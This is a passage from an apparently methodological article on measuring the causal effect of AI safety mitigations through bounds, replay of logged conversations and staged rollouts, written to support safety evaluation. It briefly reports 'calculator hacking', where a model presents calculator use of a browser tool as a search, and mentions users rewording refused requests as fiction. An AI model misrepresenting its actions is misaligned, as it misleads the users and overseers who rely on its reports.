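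Even rough knowledge of operators narrows this range. If the developer is sure that refusal training won't make prompts more common, p′ is at most one half and the effect is between −10 and +5. If it is also sure that at most half of the operators with prompts would drop them, p′ is at least one quarter and the effect is between −10 and −2.5. A developer could check the second condition by asking its largest customers or by looking at whether operators dropped their prompts after an earlier release.

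Operators may both differ and react. In the original running example, where production harm is 25%, the developer would then know only that each conversation ends up with one prompt setting or the other. E[Y_1] could again be anywhere from 0% to 50%, the range from the factorial test alone, and the effect anywhere from −25 to +25 points. The effect could be positive even if refusal training never adds harm at a fixed prompt setting. For example, if every operator dropped the prompt, the harm rate would be 40%, an increase of 15 points.

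### Linear programs for harder cases

A developer can find the bounds by hand when there is only one other mitigation, and can use a computer to search for them when there are more mitigations or unusual assumptions. The standard method, from *Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 1994), sorts units into types.

With two mitigations, each of a conversation's four potential outcomes can be harmful or harmless, which makes 16 response types. One type is harmful under every setting, for example, and another is harmful only with neither mitigation. Duarte combines each response type with the four possible natural values of A and B, giving 64 types in all. The method then has four steps:

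1. Treat the share of conversations in each type as an unknown. The shares can't be negative and must add up to 1.
2. Write each piece of data as an equation. The 40% harm rate with refusal training only, for instance, is the total share of all the types that are harmful under that setting.
3. Write each assumption as a restriction. If refusal training never adds harm, the types in which it does have a share of zero. If at most 5% of conversations have an interaction, the types with an interaction have a total share of at most 5%.
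4. Find the smallest and largest effects that any set of shares allows.

Every expression here is a sum of unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers, so this is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly and exactly. If no set of shares satisfies all the equations, either sampling error has made the figures inconsistent or something is wrong with the assumptions or the data. In the running example, for instance, production data imply that the true harm rate with neither mitigation is between 20% and 70%. If a large test found 75%, its conversations could not have been representative of production.

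Assuming that two hidden causes are independent can make the problem harder, because the share of a type may then be the product of two unknowns, and the program is no longer obviously linear. *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (Bellot, 2026) shows how to tell from a causal diagram whether a single linear program is still enough when the only data come from ordinary use and each connected group of variables has at most two hidden causes. Assumptions such as "never more harmful" keep a linear program linear and can narrow the bounds considerably. In one of Bellot's examples, such an assumption reduced their width from 0.80 to 0.45.

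For problems with products, Duarte, Finkelstein and colleagues (2023) developed an algorithm called autobounds in *An Automated Approach to Causal Inference in Discrete Settings*. The user supplies a causal diagram, the assumptions, the data and the effect of interest. The algorithm repeatedly splits the possible values into smaller regions and calculates how large or small the effect could be in each, so the bounds tighten as it runs. Data from a further experiment are easy to add because each result enters the program as one more constraint (*Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification*, 2026).

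The number of types is a serious obstacle. Three mitigations have 2,048 types, counting natural values, and four have more than a million. *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models* (2026) warns that the computation such methods require can grow rapidly and that they may not converge in complex settings. A developer can reduce the number of types by keeping any mitigation that never varies in use at its deployed setting throughout the test.

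To bound the harm rate alone, the developer can use the earlier formula instead of a program, letting b stand for each combination of the other mitigations. But the range tends to widen as more of those mitigations vary. Suppose operators choose both a prompt and a filter, each of the four combinations occurs in a quarter of conversations, and the harm rates with refusal training are 40%, 20%, 10% and 5%. The harm rate in use could be anything from 0% to 25% + 20% + 10% + 5% = 60%, although the usage-weighted average is about 19%.

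Extra mitigations can also widen bounds when operators in a test don't always use their assigned setting. *Bounds on causal effects in 2𝐾 factorial experiments with non-compliance* (Blackwell and Pashley, 2024) derives bounds for the operators who would follow their assignment on the focal mitigation whatever the other assignments were. If this group makes up 90% of all operators, the simplest version of the bounds extends about 11 points on either side of the estimate. Adding mitigations to the test tends to shrink the group, which widens the bounds.

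### Sampling error in bounds

More data makes each bound more precise but doesn't narrow the range between them. Suppose the tester in the running example had 400 conversations per cell and enough production data to make the error in that data negligible. The upper bound of +25 points would have a standard error of about 2.9 points. With 40,000 conversations per cell, the standard error would be about 0.3 points, but the range would still run from −25 to +25.

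A developer who ignored the problem and reported the usage-weighted effect with 40,000 conversations per cell would get a 95% confidence interval of about −10.4 to −9.6 points. In World 1, the true effect is +10, so the interval would be narrow but lie entirely on the wrong side of zero.

Calculating a confidence interval for a bound is also harder than for an average. A bound is often the largest or smallest of several estimates, and chance errors affect which one the formula selects. For example, suppose a bound includes the term min(q_b, p_b), both true values are 50%, p_b is known exactly, and the tester estimates q_b from 400 conversations. The formula uses 50% when the estimate is too high but uses the estimate itself when it is too low, so the errors don't cancel and the term is about 1 point too small on average. Upper bounds therefore tend to be too low and lower bounds too high,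 which makes the estimated range too narrow.

The usual standard error calculations assume that the result changes smoothly with the data, and they can fail where the formula switches from one estimate to another. In the simulations for factorial experiments, Duarte instead used a Bayesian method that draws 1,000 sets of underlying probabilities compatible with the data and calculates the bounds for each. Duarte notes that a 95% region from this method may not contain the true bounds in 95% of repeated studies. The 2026 paper on sensitivity analysis recalculates the bounds on many smaller samples drawn from the data. Under certain technical conditions, this gives valid confidence limits for each bound and a lower confidence limit for the robustness value. A developer who estimates a robustness value of 10% from a small test should report that lower limit too, because the true value could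 be well below 10%.

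## Test designs that measure the effect directly

In the running example, the bounds range from −25 to +25 percentage points because nobody has measured harm with refusal training among operators who keep their usual prompts. A developer that has not yet run its test can plan to measure this by recording each operator's prompt setting before overriding it, adding arms that change only refusal training, or releasing refusal training to randomly chosen operators first.

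### Recording the natural value first

A tester who overrides operators' prompts usually keeps no record of what each operator had chosen. A developer can keep that record by running the factorial test on logged conversations:

1. Draw a random sample of production conversations and note whether each one had a safety prompt.
2. Run each conversation again in all four cells, with and without refusal training and with and without the prompt.
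3. Calculate the harm rate in each cell separately for conversations that originally had a prompt and those that did not.
4. Take the cells in which the prompt setting matches the original one, and weight them by each group's share of production.

The last step uses the earlier formula for E[Y_a], and the test now measures every term in it. A model can answer the same request in every cell, whereas a patient can't go through the same illness under each combination of treatments.

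| Original setting | Current model | With refusal training, World 1 | With refusal training, World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt (group N) | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| Prompt (group P) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| All conversations | 25% | 35% | 15% |

Rerunning group N's conversations with refusal training and no prompt gives 60% in World 1 and 20% in World 2. A sample of 100 conversations from different deployments would be enough to distinguish the two worlds, because the standard error would be at most 5 points.

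The calculation uses only the cells that match each conversation's original setting, so a developer who wants just the single-intervention effect can skip the others. Each operator's prompt then stays unchanged, and the tester doesn't have to decide which of many possible safety prompts should count as B=1. The remaining cells help explain the result. In World 1, they would show the 40-point drop in group P without its prompts.

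### Trials that record what people would have chosen

Medical researchers use a similar design, the fully randomised preference trial. They ask patients which treatment they would prefer, then randomise them regardless. *Patients' preferences within randomised trials* (2008) identified 17 such trials. In the 11 that supplied data, the median share of patients with a preference was 56%. In eight trials of muscle and joint problems, with 1,594 patients, those who received their preferred treatment did slightly better than those who had no preference (by 0.16 standard deviations). Patients may do better partly because they are pleased with their assignment. Replay avoids this complication because operators don't see the altered copies of their conversations.

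People's stated preferences may also differ from what they would choose. Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018) addressed this in *Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials*, using an experiment on partisan news with 3,023 American adults. They asked participants what they would like to watch, then randomly assigned some to a programme and let the others choose. The second group's choices showed how far the stated preferences could be trusted. Production logs record real choices, but a developer launching a product with no operators yet would have to ask prospective ones what prompts they planned to write, and would face the same difficulty.

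*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the idea to any decision-maker that can pause before acting. In its example, gamblers choose between two slot machines, and half are inclined towards each. They win 15% of the time on the machine they are inclined to play and would win 45% of the time on the other. If inspectors assigned machines by tossing a coin, both would pay out 30% of the time. (The text gives 15% at one point, but the table implies 30%.) If the inspectors asked each gambler which machine they were about to play before tossing the coin, they would find that every gambler should switch.

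A developer should use the prompt setting from before refusal training was introduced, because some operators may change their prompts in response to the training. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) uses the same ordering when it separates the treatment a patient or doctor intends from the treatment applied. It points out that the intention comes first, so the treatment can't affect it.

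### OpenAI's replay of production traffic

OpenAI has used replay to predict how new models will behave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an older model, deleted the model's last reply and had the new model write another. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and estimated how often each new model would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

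Replay's predictions were useful but uneven. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. Where the researchers could compare it with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, replay was right 92% of the time and the existing tests were right 54% of the time. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, however, replay did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the true rate was 35.2.

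To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and compared the result with its real behaviour. The model and the conversations were the same, so any gap had to come from the replay system. These gaps accounted for most of the largest errors. A developer studying refusal training can run the same check with its current model. It should also replay both versions, instead of comparing the replayed new version with production records. If replay missed half of all harm in both versions, the replays in World 1 would show harm rising from 12.5% to 17.5%. The estimated effect would be too small but would have the right sign. If the developer compared the replayed 17.5% with the 25% in production, refusal training would appear to reduce harm.

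Williams and colleagues compared whole models that differed in many respects, so their results don't give the effect of any single mitigation. They also excluded traffic from the API, through which other companies build products on OpenAI's models. The identification problem is most serious in that traffic because those companies write their own system prompts, and the study doesn't show how well replay works there.

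### Where replay falls short

Most replays regenerate a single answer, but harm may come later in the conversation. If users reword refused requests as fiction, as they might in World 1, a replay that stopped at the refusal would miss any later harm and could make World 1 look like World 2. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating more turns did not improve their estimates much. But they were predicting overall rates of misbehaviour, and users' persistence may matter more when the change being tested is a refusal. A second model could play the user if the developer had checked that it rewords refused requests as often as real users do.

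Agents cause a similar difficulty because their actions change files and other systems. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a mock replay, which tests a new model or prompt using the tool results recorded in the original run. This is safe and inexpensive, but the new version may take an action that has no recorded result. Williams and colleagues instead had a language model simulate the tool results for about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. At first, a judge shown one real and one simulated run mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the simulator could consult the original run, the code, past tool results and read-only network services.

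Operators also can't react during replay, so it measures the effect with prompts as they were, which is the pure direct effect. In the earlier example where all operators are alike and prompt use falls from 50% to 20%, replay would give −10 points, although the total effect is −1.

Privacy rules restrict which conversations a developer can replay. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out temporary chats and business accounts. People with something to hide may be more likely to opt out, which would make the remaining logs look safer than the full traffic. A business customer that won't share its logs could run the replay itself and send the developer only the totals for each cell. Developers of open-weight models usually have no logs.

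Measuring rare harms requires very large samples. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations likely to go wrong and correcting for the oversampling in the analysis. The developer would have to apply the same correction when estimating how many conversations have prompts.

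### Arms that change only the focal mitigation

A developer can also run the comparison on a live system. Duarte lists nine groups that a study of two treatments, A and B, could include: four in which researchers set both treatments, four in which they set only one, and one in which they set neither. To estimate the single-intervention effect of A, a developer needs only the two groups in which researchers turn A on or off and don't set B.

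In the running example, the developer would randomly assign live conversations to the current model or the version with refusal training, and leave every prompt in place. The harm rate would be 25% with the current model, and 35% in World 1 or 15% in World 2 with refusal training. The developer doesn't need to know who has a prompt or why. Real users continue these conversations, so the test also captures any rewording they do after a refusal.

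A two-arm test measures the effect but doesn't explain it. If the developer also runs the factorial cells, it can split the results by natural choice. In World 1, group N's harm rate in the live arm with refusal training is 60%. The factorial cell with refusal training and no prompt averages 40% over both groups, so group P's rate without its prompts must be 20%. The developer can work this out without replaying any logs.

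Pashley, Hunter and colleagues (2022), in *Causal inference from treatment-control studies having an additional factor*, describe a simplified trial of caesarean sections. Researchers randomise how the surgeon opens the abdomen, but the surgeon decides whether to close the womb with one layer of stitches or two. Pashley and colleagues assume that every patient has the same chance π of receiving the second method of closure, however the abdomen was opened. The simple comparison of the two randomised groups then estimates the usage-weighted effect, with π as the share that has B.

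Pashley and colleagues want the main effect, so they call the difference between it and the comparison's result a bias. In the first invented test, if 90% of conversations had a safety prompt, the comparison would give −3 points, which is 4 points away from the main effect of −7 but is the right answer for a developer interested in ordinary use.

When operators choose prompts according to risk, the assumption of equal chances does not hold, but the randomised comparison still gives the single-intervention effect. In World 1, the single-intervention effect is +10 points, whereas the usage-weighted effect is −10.

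Leaving B alone can also make the estimate less precise. Pashley and colleagues show that variation in B can have this effect even when A and B don't interact. If the developer assigns conversations to arms individually, each operator serves users in both arms with a single prompt, so the test can't measure how operators would respond if all their traffic moved to the new model.

### Staged rollouts across operators

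To capture operators' responses, the developer has to randomise operators instead of conversations. It can do so during an ordinary release:

1. Randomly divide the operators into waves, balancing large and small ones.
2. Give the first wave refusal training, with the same announcement and documentation that everyone will receive later.
3. Let operators in every wave change their prompts as they wish.
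4. On dates chosen in advance, compare all traffic from the operators who have refusal training with all traffic from those still waiting.

This comparison gives the total effect, including operators' reactions. The developer must keep operators in their assigned groups even if they drop their prompts, because dropping a prompt is one of those reactions.

A randomised rollout is more reliable than comparing harm before and after a release. In OpenAI's data, the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues also warn that changes to system prompts and other adjustments confound before-and-after comparisons. In a randomised rollout, events such as a news story affect the groups with and without the mitigation alike, so they don't bias the measured difference.

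How long the test runs can change the estimate. In the example where prompt use falls from 50% to 20%, the effect is −10 points just after the release, before anyone edits a prompt. It shrinks to −5.5 points once half of the eventual reactions have happened, and finally to −1. A developer that gave refusal training to the remaining operators after two weeks might never see the smaller effect.

Rollouts also need many operators, because conversations with one operator resemble one another, as do patients in one NHS trust. The AFFINITIE trials, which Walwyn and colleagues describe, each randomised about 130 trusts to different kinds of feedback on blood transfusions and measured the outcomes on patients. If each operator supplies m conversations and the correlation between two of them is ρ, the effective sample size is the total number of conversations divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 130 operators,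 1,000 conversations each and a correlation of 0.05, the 130,000 conversations have an effective sample size of about 2,550. Collecting more from the same operators could not raise this above 2,600.

Spillovers can distort the comparison. Suppose each half of the operators starts with 100 harmful answers a day. Refusal training prevents 20 in the first wave, but 10 of them reappear when users take their requests to operators still waiting for the training. The two groups then have 80 and 110 harmful answers, a difference of 30, although the total has fallen by only 10. To measure spillovers, the developer can divide operators into groups that share users, treat only some operators in some groups, and leave other groups untreated. If harm rises among the untreated operators in partly treated groups, users are probably moving. The economist Berk Özler reports in the World Bank's *(What) Should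 you do (with) experiments with factorial designs?* that such designs work best with 41% to 50% of groups left untreated.

### The ethics of withholding a safeguard

Critics of preference trials say it is unethical to ask patients what they want and then ignore the answer. *Patients' preferences within randomised trials* replies that this may be acceptable if doctors believe that all the treatments work and the patients give informed consent. Safety tests meet these conditions less easily. An operator can consent to a test, but the operator's users may not know about it, and a harmful answer can hurt someone who never used the product.

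Replay is the easiest design to justify because the answers reach no user, so it is the right way to test removing a prompt or filter that now protects people. A live rollout is easier to defend when the safeguard is new and its benefit uncertain, as in the running example, where refusal training could make matters worse. It is also easier to defend when the developer already planned a gradual release and randomises only the order. The developer can set a harm rate at which it will stop the test, and exclude uses where a single failure could be catastrophic.

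Özler's advice for programmes that an organisation already runs is to keep the existing programme for everyone and test only an addition to it. A developer could likewise keep its current safeguards and test a new filter on top of them. The developer usually has to decide whether to add the filter to its present system, and this test measures the effect of doing so.

### Comparing the costs

Testing the single-intervention effect of each of k mitigations takes k + 1 arms, while a full factorial test has 2^k cells. One arm leaves the system unchanged, and each of the others adds one mitigation. This design needs fewer versions of the system but more conversations, because a factorial test uses every conversation to estimate every main effect. For two treatments and a shared control group, Özler recommends putting about 42% of the sample in the control group and 29% in each treatment group.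 With k treatments, the control group should be √k times as large as each treatment group. If outcomes vary equally in every arm, this design then needs (1 + √k)²/4 times as many conversations as a factorial test to estimate each single-intervention effect as precisely as the factorial test estimates a main effect.

| Mitigations | Factorial cells | Arms that change one at a time | Conversations relative to factorial |
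|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1.5 times |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 1.9 times |
| 5 | 32 | 6 | 2.6 times |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 4.3 times |

For mitigations that act during training, producing another version of the model usually takes far more compute than running more conversations. O'Brien and colleagues reported 15,600 processor-hours per run for their small models. At that rate, 32 separate runs would take about 500,000 processor-hours, and six would take about 94,000. A developer interested in one mitigation needs only two versions, and the current model can serve as one of them.

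### Why fractional designs do not help

Fractional factorial tests also reduce the number of versions, but they run only some of the cells in the full factorial test. They therefore can't identify the single-intervention effect if the full test can't.

Suppose the tester in the running example adds a third factor that has no effect, a new name for the chatbot. A balanced half of the eight combinations consists of refusal training only, the prompt only, the new name only, and all three together. Their harm rates are 40%, 20%, 50% and 10%, respectively, in both worlds. The estimated main effect of refusal training is ½[(40 + 10) − (20 + 50)] = −10 points, the same as in the full test, and it still has the wrong sign in World 1.

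Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, gave a coding agent four optional aids for writing the input files of scientific simulators: document search, a memory sheet, a file checker, and a gate that stops the agent from finishing with invalid files. The four aids can be combined in sixteen ways, and a half fraction would need only eight. But the most useful aid depended on the simulator. The gate helped most with OpenFOAM, where files were often missing, while memory and search helped with LAMMPS, where choosing correct values was the difficulty. Laboratories would probably install the aids that suit their own simulator, so an aid's average effect over balanced combinations, whether sixteen or eight, would misrepresent what adding it does for them. Recording each laboratory's simulator would help far more than running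 the other eight combinations.

The best designs for studying interactions can be especially unlike ordinary use. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) proves that, when researchers assign each treatment independently at random, a probability of one half is close to optimal for estimating interactions. Assigning safety prompts this way would override about half of operators' choices, so the tester would need a record of those choices to estimate the effect in ordinary use.

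### What a report should state

Walwyn and colleagues urge researchers to state their objectives first, because the objectives determine which effect to estimate. For a safety mitigation, readers also need to know how the rest of the system was configured. The example below is for a staged rollout of refusal training.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Effect wanted | Change in the share of conversations with a harmful answer 12 weeks after operators receive refusal training, including any changes they make to their prompts |
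| Settings of the other mitigations | Output filter on at its usual threshold; operators free to write, edit or drop prompts |
| Who sets them in use | The developer sets the filter and operators write the prompts; 50% of conversations had a safety prompt before the change and 20% afterwards |
| Cell results | Harmful answers and total conversations in each arm, split by whether the operator had a prompt before the test |

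If the developer also ran a factorial test, the report should give the result for every cell, even when the interaction is not statistically significant. Özler warns against the common practice of testing for an interaction and dropping it from the analysis if it is not significant. With even a modest real interaction, this can raise the false positive rate from the intended 5% to between 12% and 36%. Readers can use the cell results to calculate the simple effects and weight them to match their own use. If the results are also split by operators' original settings, readers can calculate the single-intervention effect with prompts left as they were.
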